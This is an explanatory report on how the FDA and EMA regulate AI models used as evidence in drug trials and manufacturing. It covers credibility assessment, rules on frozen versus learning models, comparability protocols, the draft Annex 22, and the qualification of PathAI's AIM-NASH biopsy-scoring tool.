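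The FDA's rating of Drug B is open to question for the same reason. If a badly set filling machine underfills every vial in a batch, a sample will reveal the problem. Scattered faults are much harder to catch this way. Suppose 20 vials in a batch of 10,000 are underfilled and staff measure 50 at random. They have a little under a 10 percent chance of finding even one bad vial. The manufacturer relies almost entirely on the camera to catch faults of this kind, so a reviewer could reasonably rate its influence as higher than low. The FDA acknowledges that rating model risk takes judgment and wants to discuss the rating with the company early.

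The FDA may ask for very little information about some models rated low-risk, but for a model rated high-risk it may ask for everything in the fourth step and more. It also expects high-risk models to meet stricter performance targets, without giving numbers. The sponsor of Drug A would know that its model has to be very good at spotting people at risk, but not whether 95 percent sensitivity would be enough.

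### What a company has to document

The fourth step is to write a plan for establishing the model's credibility. For a high-risk model such as Drug A's, the FDA could ask the company to document all of the following:

- the model's inputs, outputs, structure and parameters, and the reasons for choosing this kind of model
- the training data, from which the model learns, and the tuning data, which developers use to compare trained versions, including how the company collected, labeled and divided them
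- the training method, and what the developers did to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that do not hold for new cases
- any pre-trained model that the developers started from, and the data behind it
- the test data, how the company kept them independent of the training and tuning data, and how well they match the cases the model will meet in use
- the model's performance on the test data, with a confidence interval for every estimate
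- the performance of the human and the model together, if a person takes part in the decision
- the uncertainty of the model's predictions, its limitations and possible biases
- the checks on the software code, and a record of version changes

The data have to be "fit for use", which the FDA defines as relevant and reliable. Relevant data contain the right variables and enough representative patients or factory output. Reliable data are accurate, complete and traceable.

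Independent test data matter because a model can score well on cases it has already seen but poorly on new ones. The FDA suggests taking test data from a different clinical trial or health system, or, in manufacturing, from different batches. A company that used some of the same data for development and testing should explain why that was appropriate.

Confidence intervals are especially important when the harmful event is rare. Suppose the sponsor of Drug A tests its model on 1,000 people from an earlier trial, 50 of whom had the reaction, and the model rates 48 of those 50 as high risk. The measured sensitivity is 96 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 86.5 to 98.9 percent. At the lower end, the model would miss more than one in eight of the people who go on to have the reaction, and they would be sent home. Sensitivity is calculated only from people who had the reaction,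 so adding thousands who did not would not narrow the interval.

The FDA wants results for the human and the model together because people do not use a model's output predictably. Testing the model alone would not show whether a doctor overrules a correct warning, or trusts a wrong all-clear that they would have questioned from a colleague.

The request for information about pre-trained models may be the hardest to meet, because a drug company cannot describe training data that an outside supplier keeps secret. The FDA asks for each item only "as applicable", so it could accept less, but the draft does not explain what a company could offer instead. Extensive testing on independent data seems the most likely substitute, since it shows how the model performs regardless of how the supplier built it.

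### Carrying out the plan and judging the result

In the fifth step, the company carries out the plan. In the sixth, it writes a credibility assessment report covering the results and any departures from the plan. Some companies will submit the report with an application or before a meeting with the FDA, while others will keep it on file for inspectors. The FDA wants to decide with each company in advance whether it will submit the report. For safety monitoring after approval, companies generally keep such documents themselves and provide them on request.

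The seventh step is to decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If either the company or the FDA finds that it is not, the draft lists five possible outcomes:

1. The company adds other kinds of evidence, which reduces the model's influence.
2. It tests the model more rigorously or adds development data.
3. It introduces controls to reduce the risk.
4. It changes the modeling approach.
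5. It accepts that the model is inadequate, and the context of use is rejected or revised.

The sponsor of Drug A could, for example, add a doctor's assessment, collect data on more people who had the reaction, or have low-risk participants spend the night near a hospital. It could also use the model for a narrower task, such as choosing which inpatients need the closest monitoring.

Most of these remedies work only if the company finds the problem early. Once a trial is over, the company cannot monitor people it sent home. If it used a model to measure the trial's main outcome and reviewers reject the measurements, it may be able to have experts score the stored images again, but it cannot recover information that nobody recorded. Companies therefore have good reason to follow the FDA's advice and discuss the risk rating and the plan with the agency before carrying out the assessment. Before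 the first discussion, the company needs to complete the first three steps and outline its proposed tests. It can add the details after hearing the FDA's views.

A company can raise these matters in existing types of formal meetings with the FDA, including those before an IND. The draft also lists specialized programs for innovative trial designs, digital health technologies, manufacturing and safety monitoring. The safety monitoring program is for exchanging information about the technology, and companies cannot use it to get compliance advice.

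### Why most submissions need no change plan

The FDA expects to judge most AI evidence for drugs from locked data, so a pre-approved plan for changing the model would usually serve no purpose. If a company uses a model to measure tumors in scans from a completed trial and retrains the model a month later, the trial results stay the same. The main exception is manufacturing, where older rules on production changes can cover model updates.

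The sponsor of Drug A would run its model each time a new participant joined the trial, perhaps over several years and at many hospitals. If a laboratory changed its test method during that time, the model's predictions could become less accurate, and the sponsor would have good reason to retrain it. The FDA recognizes in its draft that a model's performance can change over time or between sites, but its advice on handling changes focuses on manufacturing and does not explain how to update a model during a trial.

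### The European rule for pivotal trials

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, addresses this question directly in its *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024). The paper rules out "incremental learning" in late-stage pivotal trials, which provide the main evidence for approval, meaning that a model may not keep learning from new data during such a trial. The sponsor can still change the model deliberately, but it must first go to the regulator to amend the statistical analysis plan, which sets in advance how the sponsor will analyze the results.

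The sponsor must also freeze all its models and data processing before it locks the trial database and learns which participants received the drug. If it makes an unplanned change after opening the data, the EMA treats the analysis as post hoc and will not accept it as confirmation that the drug works. Otherwise a sponsor could try several versions of a model and keep the one that made the drug look best. A model that kept learning during the trial would also measure the first and last patients by different standards, even if the analysts were honest.

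The EMA is less strict about models used for safety monitoring after approval. It allows models that classify side-effect reports and score their severity to keep learning, provided that the company checks and documents their performance. But if the EMA approves a drug on condition that the company runs a further study, it may require frozen models in that study too.

The EMA is stricter than the FDA about testing. Before a company uses a model for something as important as a pivotal trial's primary endpoint, the EMA wants the model tested on data collected after it was built. The FDA's draft asks for independent data but does not require them to be new. The EMA is concerned that information from old test data can leak into development unnoticed. For instance, the same patient may appear in two databases, or the developers may already know how the earlier trials turned out. If a model fails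 its test and the developers keep working on it, the EMA requires a completely new test set for the next attempt.

For a high-stakes model that it has not already qualified, the EMA may also request the full model architecture, development logs and training data, where the FDA's draft asks for descriptions. The EMA prefers models whose workings people can follow, and a developer who wants to use a "black box" should show that a transparent model does not perform well enough. The FDA asks companies to explain their choice of model but does not favor any type. If the model comes from another company, the EMA expects that company to have supplied the details through a qualification procedure for the specific context of use. That looks demanding for the supplier of a general-purpose model, who may have thousands of customers and little interest in any one trial.

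The two agencies also describe risk differently. The EMA uses "high patient risk" for systems that affect patient safety and "high regulatory impact" for those that strongly influence a regulator's decision. According to RAPS's *EMA adopts reflection paper*, these terms replaced the 2023 draft's single label, "high risk". Drug A's model would be a high patient risk even in an early trial. A model that scores scans for a pivotal trial's main outcome might never endanger a participant, but it would have high regulatory impact because a mistake could lead the EMA to approve a drug that does not work. The FDA's rating of decision consequence would cover both dangers, so the two approaches will probably often reach similar results.

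The EMA and FDA differ more on scope. The EMA includes drug discovery, although it considers the regulatory impact low if a poor model would harm only the developer. If discovery results become part of the evidence for the drug, the company should follow the same principles as for nonclinical studies. In practice this is close to the FDA's draft, which would also cover a model whose output a company submits as nonclinical evidence. But the EMA also wants the sponsor to check such discovery models and their data for bias against people with less common genetic traits. It also covers the use of AI to draft or translate product information, which companies should supervise closely, checking the text for plausible-sounding errors.

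The reflection paper is final but has less formal standing than its detail suggests. It is not a regulatory guidance document, according to 2025 workshop slides published by EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry. The EMA will probably publish more, since its AI work plan runs until 2028 and the industry association EFPIA expects further guidance under it.

### The ten joint principles

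The FDA and the EMA published a shared set of principles in January 2026. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) fits them on two pages:

1. Develop and use AI in line with ethical, human-centered values.
2. Match testing, safeguards and oversight to the context of use and the model risk.
3. Follow the relevant legal, scientific, cybersecurity and regulatory standards.
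4. Define the context of use clearly.
5. Involve experts in both the technology and its use throughout.
6. Document the sources and processing of data, and protect sensitive information.
7. Use sound design and software practices, with data that are fit for use.
8. Test the complete system, including how people interact with it.
9. Monitor the system on a schedule and re-evaluate it periodically, for example to deal with data drift.
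10. Explain the system's uses, performance, limits and updates in plain language.

Context of use and model risk are central to the FDA's draft, and the EMA has now adopted both terms. That should help a company explaining the same model to both agencies. However, the principles do not settle whether a model may keep learning during a trial or whether a company must test it on new data. They cover evidence from nonclinical studies onward and, like the FDA's draft, do not mention discovery. A sponsor planning a single pivotal trial for both markets would be wise to freeze its model and test it on new data, since the EMA expects both and the FDA's draft discourages neither.

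The principles are not formal guidance. The law firm McGuireWoods, in its summary *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, interprets them as a sign that both agencies will issue guidance.

### Still a draft in December 2026

The FDA does not appear to have finalized its draft by early December 2026. Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development* still listed it as pending in July. The FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which records new drug guidance, shows no final version between 12 January and 20 October, and there has been no sign of one since. The same record shows that the FDA finalized M15, an international guideline on model-informed drug development, on 3 June. Companies that use AI to predict doses will probably want to read M15 alongside the draft.

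The FDA asked for comments on the draft within 90 days of publication, but its drug center has not summarized them on its AI page. The page lists an October 2025 public workshop among the influences on the draft, although the draft came out nine months earlier. The workshop discussion will presumably influence the final version.

The joint principles only partly meet ElZarrad's wish for principles-based guidance, because one of the ten requires a clear context of use. Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as the drug center's contact, now works for Parexel, a company that runs trials for drug makers. In July 2026 she told PharmaVoice that she would like the FDA to streamline its policymaking on issues such as how companies validate AI tools for clinical trials.

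The FDA's drug center is planning more specific guidance. In February 2026, its *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) listed a document on quality considerations for AI in drug manufacturing, which was new to the agenda that year, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA's CDER agenda includes new guidance on digital health technologies*. Eglovitch also reported that the center added four topics in July, including software assurance for AI in manufacturing and clinical investigations. Software assurance generally means checking, in proportion to the risk, that a computer system is fit for its job. This guidance could therefore help the makers of Drug A and Drug B show that their systems run as intended, but it is less clear whether it would specify how accurate a high-risk model has to be.

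## Changing AI models in drug manufacturing

When a drug company replaces machines, moves production or changes suppliers, long-standing FDA rules determine whether the agency needs to review the change. The same rules apply to changes to an AI model that helps control production or check the product. They allow a company to agree with the FDA in advance on how it will test and report a particular kind of change. Such an agreement is the closest equivalent in US drug regulation to the change plans for devices.

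FDA's discussion paper *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Manufacturing* (2023) describes how factories might use AI. A model could search development data for good processing conditions, adjust a running process in response to sensor readings, detect failing equipment or faulty packaging, or group complaints to find recurring problems. Several manufacturers had already reported using AI to help control a process. A model that only picks processing conditions during development is used once, but if a model adjusts machines or decides whether to release a batch, every later version can affect the drug.

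### The ordinary rule for changes

Federal law requires a company to assess how a manufacturing change affects a drug before selling the changed product. How the company tells the FDA depends on how likely the change is to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency. Two regulations, 21 CFR 314.70 for most drugs and 21 CFR 601.12 for biological products, set out the reporting categories.

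| Category | Potential for harm | When the company may sell the changed product |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval supplement | Substantial | After the FDA approves the change |
| Changes being effected in 30 days | Moderate | 30 days after the FDA receives the supplement, unless the agency objects |
| Changes being effected | Moderate, for certain changes such as an added test that gives more assurance of quality | As soon as the FDA receives the supplement |
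| Annual report | Minimal | Immediately, with a description in the next annual report |

The choice of category can lengthen or shorten a company's wait by months. For brand-name drugs, the FDA aims to review most prior-approval manufacturing supplements within four months. Neither regulation mentions AI, so a company has to judge a retrained model by the same general standard it would apply to a new mixing machine.

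### Established conditions and comparability protocols

Guideline Q12 of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies write common standards, describes two ways to make this more predictable. The FDA adopted Q12 as guidance in May 2021.

The first is to define a drug's established conditions, the parts of an approved manufacturing process that the company must report if it changes them. A drug application contains much manufacturing detail, and it is often unclear which parts the company may change freely. Under Q12, the company proposes a list of established conditions, explains its choices, and suggests a reporting category for changes to each one. Once the FDA agrees, the company can manage all other changes within its own quality system without reporting them.

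The second is a comparability protocol, a plan for testing and reporting a future change. The company describes the change, the tests it will run and the limits the results must meet. It can include the protocol in its original application or add it later through a prior approval supplement. If the company then makes the change and the results meet the limits, it can usually report the change in a lower category than otherwise required. If they don't, the ordinary rules apply.

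Comparability protocols are much older than the device plans. FDA regulations have allowed them for biological products since 1997. A company can propose one for an AI model without waiting for new guidance.

### Life cycle maintenance in the 2025 draft

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI evidence connects these tools to AI models in a short section on "life cycle maintenance", the planned work of keeping a model fit for its context of use as things change. The section uses manufacturing as its example, but the FDA notes that this maintenance may also matter elsewhere, such as after a drug is approved.

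The company should keep measuring the model's performance. Its maintenance plan should state what it will measure, how often, and what result will trigger a new test of the model. The FDA gives no figures for any of this.

The company should evaluate changes through the factory's existing change management system. These include deliberate retraining, changes that a self-evolving model makes on its own, and changes elsewhere in the factory that could make the model less accurate. Depending on a change's effect, the company may have to repeat part of the credibility assessment, including retraining and retesting the model.

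The detailed maintenance plan generally stays at the factory, where FDA inspectors can review it. The marketing application contains only a summary, and only for models specific to that product or process. The reviewers who approve the drug may therefore see much less of the plan than an inspector would.

Under the FDA's draft, a company should report a model change to the agency if it affects the model's performance. How the company reports the change can depend on how much it affects the model's performance and the quality of the drug. The FDA doesn't say what the company should compare the new performance with. Suppose a model has become much less accurate since approval, and retraining restores its original accuracy. The company could defend comparing the retrained model with the model just before retraining, which would show a large change, or with the model at approval, which would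 show almost none.

The draft lets a company avoid that argument by proposing "model-related elements" as established conditions, together with a plan for managing changes to them. If the plan is in the marketing application, the company can learn in advance which changes it may make without a prior submission. The wording does not rule out a requirement to report those changes afterward.

### A worked example: measuring tablet potency

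Suppose a company makes tablets that should each contain 100 mg of a drug, and the average for a batch must be between 95 and 105 mg. A sensor shines near-infrared light on tablets as they leave the press. Different substances absorb different wavelengths, so a model can estimate potency from the pattern of absorption. The company trained the model on tablets whose potency its laboratory had measured. It now releases batches based on the model's estimates, without routine laboratory tests, so the model risk is probably high.

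The supplier of the tablets' filler, their main inactive ingredient, goes out of business. The replacement filler meets the same specification but holds slightly more water, which absorbs near-infrared light strongly. The company makes trial batches with the new filler and compares the model's estimates with laboratory results. It then retrains the model on some of these batches and tests the original and retrained versions on tablets from other batches.

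| Model | Filler | Average error | Typical error (root mean square) | Within limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Old | +0.1 mg | 1.1 mg | Yes |
| Original | New | −2.8 mg | 3.0 mg | No |
| Retrained | New | +0.3 mg | 1.2 mg | Yes |
| Retrained | Old | −0.2 mg | 1.2 mg | Yes |

The model's average error can't exceed 1 mg in either direction, and its typical error can't exceed 1.5 mg. With the new filler, the original model's estimates are 2.8 mg too low. A batch averaging 107 mg would appear to average about 104 mg, and the company would release it. Because of this data drift, the company can't keep using the model with the new filler.

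**With an agreed protocol**, the company can retrain the model if it keeps the same type of algorithm and the same wavelengths. The company foresaw a change of filler when it applied for approval, and its protocol contains the limits above. It confirms that the protocol covers the change, checks that the retrained model meets the limits, and starts using it. The FDA agreed that the company could describe such a change in its annual report. The company reports the new filler separately, unless the protocol covers that too.

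The company could not have used the protocol if the retrained model had missed a limit, or if the company had switched to a different type of algorithm, even one that gave better results.

Without a protocol, the company runs the same tests but has to choose a reporting category itself. It might argue that the retrained model measures potency as well as the original did, so the potential for harm is minimal. An FDA reviewer might answer that the company relies on the model to release every batch, and that a badly retrained model could lead it to release tablets of the wrong strength. If the company files a 30-day supplement and the FDA decides that the change needs prior approval, the company has to wait for that approval. In the meantime, it can use up its stock of the old filler or, if its approved application allows, go back to releasing batches based on laboratory tests.

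The protocol eliminates the wait and the risk that a reviewer will find the tests inadequate after the company has run them, though the company must still do the same laboratory work. For example, if the 90 test tablets came from only three batches, a reviewer could object that tablets from one batch are much alike, so 90 tablets provide little more information about differences between batches than three would. It is better for the company and the reviewer to discuss this before the supplier disappears.

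The company might be able to reduce its reporting further through established conditions. It could propose that the type of algorithm, the wavelengths and the two accuracy limits be established conditions, but not the model's internal parameters. If the FDA accepted this, the company would not have to report a retraining that stayed within the limits, because no established condition would have changed. It is unclear whether the agency would accept such a list for a model used to release every batch.

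### How this compares with a device plan

A comparability protocol resembles a PCCP in its logic, but the steps differ in several ways.

| Step | Device with a PCCP | Drug with a comparability protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | The FDA authorizes a list of changes, a method for making and testing them, and an impact assessment | The FDA approves the type of change, the tests and limits, and a reporting category |
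| What must stay the same | The device's intended use | The quality of the drug |
| If the new version passes | The maker releases it without a new submission | The company uses it and reports it in the agreed category |
| If it fails | The maker withholds it or files a new submission | The company drops it or uses the ordinary reporting rules |
| Who learns of the change | Users, through labeling or notices | The FDA, but normally not doctors or patients |

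Device makers have somewhat more freedom than drug companies, which usually still have to send the FDA a report. The FDA has also given device makers far more detailed instructions. Its guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) covers topics such as reusing test data and restoring an earlier version, while drug companies have to work out the equivalent from general rules on manufacturing changes and draft guidance on AI evidence.

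In one respect, though, the FDA has less reason to worry about a changing model in a drug factory than about one in a device that reads scans. A laboratory can measure the tablets directly, without relying on the model, and can retest stored samples months later if someone doubts the retrained version. With a scan, it may take a biopsy or years of follow-up to establish the correct diagnosis. A tablet factory can therefore catch a bad update fairly easily, as long as it keeps doing some laboratory tests.

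Neither the FDA's 2023 discussion paper nor its 2025 draft names an approved drug whose maker uses a comparability protocol for an AI model. One may exist without being publicly known, because companies treat most details of their manufacturing as trade secrets. The maker of Fibresolve, a lung-scan software product, published the results of an update under its PCCP, but there is no public equivalent in drug manufacturing, so there is no public evidence of what limits the FDA accepts for a model used there.

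### Models that learn during production

The tablet company retrains its model once, deliberately, and tests it before use. In its 2023 paper, the FDA worried more about models that keep learning as new data arrive. It said it may be hard to decide when such a model counts as an established condition and which of its changes a company should report. It also asked how inspectors would examine a continuously updated control model, and how a company would show that its product was still comparable after the model had changed the manufacturing conditions. The FDA expected comparability to be hardest to show for biological products, which are often harder to characterize than a simple chemical.

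Under the 2025 draft, companies may propose parts of a model as established conditions, but the FDA does not explain how they would test a continuously learning model that may be different an hour later. One practical solution is to let the model learn in the background while a locked version runs the production line, and to replace the locked version only after the new one passes its tests. A comparability protocol could cover these replacements, but the model in use would no longer be learning continuously.

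Another difficulty can arise when a manufacturer stores its production data with a cloud company that also analyzes the data and updates the models. The FDA allows manufacturers to use contractors under proper oversight, but the 2023 paper warns that existing contracts may not cover the risks of AI. Inspectors could then struggle to confirm that the cloud company updates its software safely. The tablet company's protocol would be of little use if its supplier could retrain the model without telling the tablet company.

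The paper also includes questions about AI models that help select the content of personalized products such as cancer vaccines. The FDA describes this selection as a possible early step in manufacturing. Retraining such a model might change what the next patient receives, so it is hard to see how a company could apply a test of sameness designed for tablets.

The FDA wrote the paper to gather opinions, stated that it conveys no policy, and later used the comments in preparing the 2025 draft. The manufacturing guidance on the drug center's February 2026 agenda would address the subject directly, but the FDA lists it as a planned draft, so companies would still have to wait for a final version after the draft came out.

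The FDA does not seem to have released its guidance on AI in drug manufacturing as of early December 2026. Between mid-July and mid-August, it added a draft on drug containers to its list of new guidance but nothing on AI in manufacturing, and there has been no sign of the document since.

### Europe's draft Annex 22

European regulators have proposed a stricter approach. In July 2025, the EU opened a consultation on adding an AI annex to its guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards for running a drug factory. EMA inspectors drafted the annex with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international group of inspection authorities, to keep standards aligned across countries, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*.

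PIC/S's consultation draft, *Annex 22*, would restrict the AI models used in "critical" applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Only models that do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input would be allowed. Models that keep learning "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and neither should generative AI. For non-critical uses, a company could use generative AI if qualified staff were responsible for checking that its output was suitable.

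The tablet model would be acceptable under this draft because it is locked and the company replaces it deliberately. The company would have to document any change to the model, the production process or the physical objects the model examines, including a new filler. It would then have to decide whether to retest the model, and fully justify any decision not to. It would also have to monitor the incoming data for drift. Staff who had seen the test data could train the model only if they worked alongside a colleague who had not seen it.

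A model would also have to meet acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces, which could be difficult for the company. The tablet model learned potency from laboratory results, so it will rarely match the laboratory's accuracy on a single tablet, but it can measure thousands of them. Whether an inspector would count that as equal performance probably depends on how the company defines the process it is replacing.

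Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a November 2026 column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a European drug company that used a locked AI model to rate the seriousness of production problems. The model was trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but the company then used it at a packaging site. It rated every problem there as low or medium risk, though some should have been rated high. This was partly because the site's reports lacked words such as "sterile" that the model's ratings relied on. Staff approved each rating because each looked reasonable, and reviewers found the error only when they compared several months of ratings by site. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the model at a site it was not trained on. Locking the model did not prevent the error,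 but the draft annex's rules on monitoring and change control might have.

Annex 22 governs how factories operate. Companies report changes to approved drugs under separate EU rules, which also allow them to agree on a change protocol in advance. For models that control a process, the international drug industry federation IFPMA (2026) also points companies to a preliminary EMA paper from March 2024 that can apply to AI.

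The draft drew about 1,300 comments, and many companies want more freedom to use AI. ISPE, a professional society for pharmaceutical engineers, argued that manufacturers should be able to use learning models and generative AI even in critical work if they rigorously evaluate and control them. Brendan Cuddy of the EMA told Cell & Gene (2026) that commenters favored judging AI by its risk and use rather than by type of technology.

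The EMA has reopened the question of how Annex 22 should treat AI models that adapt. For a workshop that began on 30 June 2026, it asked experts how the annex could accommodate these models, how a company would validate them, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of technical safeguards and human oversight would be enough (EMA, *Good manufacturing practice*). An industry representative was due to lead the opening discussion on regulatory pathways for such models, according to the EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026).

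ISPE is right that the proposed ban would exclude some useful systems, but manufacturers may lose less than it appears. They could still retrain a model every week and install each new version after testing it. They could not run an untested version, which seems a reasonable restriction for a model that decides whether a batch is safe to sell, until someone can answer the EMA's question about validation.

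Annex 22 has no final text yet, and its wording on learning models could change. In February 2026 the EMA expected to finish it by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, put publication in early 2027. The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online.

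## AIM-NASH, an AI tool for reading liver biopsies in trials

AIM-NASH, a program from the Boston company PathAI, proposes scores for liver biopsies in fatty liver disease trials, and a pathologist reviews the scores. The standard measurement in these trials is a pathologist's judgment of a tissue sample, so there is no laboratory check like the one a drug factory can use to test a model's estimate of a tablet's potency. In 2025, AIM-NASH became the first AI tool that either the EMA or the FDA had qualified for use in drug trials.

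### Why the scores matter

The disease is metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), which doctors used to call NASH. Fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring, sometimes leading to cirrhosis or liver cancer. It affects around 1.5 to 6.5 percent of American adults, according to Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool in fatty liver disease* (2025).

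A pathologist scores each biopsy on two stained slides. The first shows fat (graded 0 to 3), inflammation (0 to 3) and "ballooning", or swollen, damaged cells (0 to 2), and the three grades are added to give an activity score. The second shows fibrosis, or scarring, staged from 0 (none) to 4 (cirrhosis). Trials typically enroll patients with an activity score of at least 4 and fibrosis of stage 2 or higher, then take another biopsy months later. A patient may count as a responder if fibrosis falls by one stage, so a single point can decide who enters a trial and whether the drug appears to work.

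Pathologists often differ by a point on the activity score. In an early trial of the drug resmetirom, one reader found that 56 percent of treated patients improved by at least two points, while a second reader found 42 percent. Both saw a significant benefit over placebo, but a weaker drug might have passed with one reader and failed with the other. Sponsors can use a panel of two pathologists, with a third to settle disagreements, but this takes time and scarce specialists. PathAI wants to replace the panel with one pathologist using AIM-NASH.

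### What the software does and what the pathologist decides

A laboratory scans both slides. One AIM-NASH model finds flaws in the image, and others label each pixel as fat, inflammation, scar tissue and so on. PathAI trained these models on 116,346 annotations from 76 pathologists. Further models convert the labeled pixels into the four scores. They learned from the scores of ten liver specialists. During training, they also estimated how far each specialist tended to score high or low, so that the final output would exclude those tendencies.

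The pathologist checks that the sample is usable, looks for signs of other disease, and accepts or rejects each score. Colored overlays can show where the software found each feature.

Under the workflow in the European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), a pathologist can reject an AIM-NASH score only if it differs from their own by two points or more. The slide then goes to a second pathologist, and if the two cannot agree, the first pathologist's score is final. In PathAI's main study, pathologists differed from the software by one point in 15 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in less than 2 percent.

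When a pathologist and the software disagree by one fibrosis stage, the software's score is kept, even though a one-stage difference is as large as the improvement many trials are designed to detect. The FDA (2025) describes pathologists as "fully responsible for final interpretation", but under this workflow they can do little to change the result in most disputed cases. The model's influence is high in the terms of the FDA's draft on AI evidence. The EMA accepted the rule because it limits individual bias, and advises sponsors to test whether a drug's apparent effect changes when they use the software's scores for the rejected slides instead of the pathologists'.

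### How a tool becomes qualified

The FDA qualifies tools for drug development under section 507 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the 21st Century Cures Act added in 2016. The process has three steps:

1. **Letter of intent.** The developer explains why drug companies need the tool and proposes a context of use.
2. **Qualification plan.** The developer sets out the evidence it has and the studies it will run. The FDA has six months to review the plan.
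3. **Full qualification package.** The developer submits all its evidence, and the FDA has ten months to decide.

The review times come from AgencyIQ's *Sluggish biomarker program offers FDA opportunity for reform*. According to FDA's *About Biomarkers and Qualification*, any CDER drug program can use a biomarker once FDA has qualified it, and the sponsor does not have to resubmit the evidence for it.

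PathAI filed its letter of intent on 30 April 2020 and received the FDA's response that September. The FDA qualified AIM-NASH more than five years later. The two review periods total only 16 months, so much of the remaining time probably went into planning and running the studies.

AIM-NASH went through the FDA's Biomarker Qualification Program. The software is new, but it produces conventional scores that measure disease in tissue. The FDA's older programs cover biomarkers, clinical outcome assessments and animal models. Developers whose tools fit none of these can apply to ISTAND (Innovative Science and Technology Approaches for New Drugs), which the FDA opened as a pilot in 2020 and which uses the same three steps. ISTAND suits tools such as chips lined with living human cells, which researchers use to study a drug's toxicity. In January 2024 the FDA admitted an AI tool for rating the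 severity of depression and anxiety to ISTAND, which is only the start of the process.

In Europe, PathAI took advice from the EMA in 2021 and applied in June 2023. The EMA published a draft opinion for comment in December 2024 and adopted the final one less than three months later.

### Accuracy against a panel

PathAI's main study used 1,501 biopsy samples from three completed drug trials. Pairs of expert pathologists set the reference score for each sample, with a third to break ties. At least three of eight other pathologists then read each sample unaided, and one of another six read it with AIM-NASH.

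The study measured agreement with weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement between two sets of scores with the disagreement expected by chance:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

In calculating kappa, a two-point difference counts twice as much as a one-point difference. If two readers are 0.4 stages apart on average and would be 1.2 stages apart by chance, kappa is 1 − 0.4/1.2, or about 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

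| Feature | Unaided readers | Readers with AIM-NASH | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.04) |
| Inflammation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 (0.07 to 0.17) |
| Ballooning | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.19) |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.04) |

PathAI had to show that pathologists using the tool were no more than 0.1 worse than unaided readers. Those using the tool met that standard for every feature and did better than unaided readers on inflammation and ballooning, the two features pathologists find hardest. The tool made almost no difference to accuracy on fibrosis, where a single stage can decide a trial's outcome. The software alone scored nearly the same as it did with a pathologist, which is unsurprising because the pathologist could seldom overrule it.

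The EMA pointed out that an individual reader is not the most relevant comparison, because the tool is meant to replace a panel. PathAI therefore combined the unaided readers' scores into a second panel. AIM-NASH stayed within the 0.1 margin but agreed with the reference slightly less well than the second panel did. PathAI (2025) was therefore a little generous when it called the tool "as accurate as a consensus of pathologists" in its announcement. The FDA's more modest summary is that pathologists using the tool matched the expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did.

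Pathologists using AIM-NASH correctly identified more of the patients with stage 2 or 3 fibrosis than unaided readers did (by 9.3 percentage points), but fewer of the patients without it (by 8.6 points). A trial for those stages would probably fill faster but include more people who should not be in it.

Fewer than 1 percent of the study's samples had stage 0 fibrosis, meaning no scarring, because the trials that supplied them had recruited sick patients. If a drug works very well, more of the biopsies at the end of a trial will look like this. PathAI has promised to collect more stage 0 samples.

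All of these comparisons use the experts' consensus as the correct answer, so they cannot show whether AIM-NASH scores predict liver failure or death better than a pathologist's scores do.

### Getting the same answer twice

The stronger argument for the tool is consistency. In a separate study of 607 samples, PathAI had about 140 of the slides scanned repeatedly to see whether the software's scores changed. The table shows how often two readings gave exactly the same score.

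| Feature | One pathologist, reading twice | Two pathologists | AIM-NASH, same scanner on different days | AIM-NASH, different sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 72% | 70% | 93% | 86% |
| Inflammation | 55% | 45% | 96% | 85% |
| Ballooning | 70% | 56% | 96% | 91% |
| Fibrosis | 72% | 62% | 93% | 87% |

The first column comes from an earlier published study, which the EMA thought was close to a worst case. Even so, the software was far more consistent than people.

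PathAI advertises the algorithm as "100% repeatable", which is true when it rereads the same image file. When a technician rescans the same slide, some scores change, and when another site scans it, the fibrosis stage changes in about one case in eight. The company had aimed to show more than 85 percent agreement between sites but did so only for ballooning. A patient whose liver had not changed could therefore seem to improve because a different laboratory scanned the second biopsy. The EMA recommends that trials standardize staining and scanning as far as possible.

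### What the two agencies accepted

The EMA's human medicines committee adopted its opinion on 27 February 2025, and the agency announced it on 20 March. The FDA announced its decision on 8 December. That announcement does not include the formal context of use, so part of the right-hand column relies on PathAI's description in *A New Path Forward*.

| | EMA | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | Phase 2 and 3 trials in MASH | Phase 2 and 3 trials in MASH |
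| Purpose | Enrolling patients, and measuring primary or secondary outcomes that depend on biopsies | The same, with outcomes limited to those supporting accelerated approval |
| Pathologist's role | One central pathologist checks the sample and accepts or rejects each of the four scores | Pathologists review the slide image and the scores, then accept or reject them |
| Scanner | Aperio AT2 only | Not given in the announcement |
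| Software version | The locked version that the EMA assessed | Not given in the announcement |

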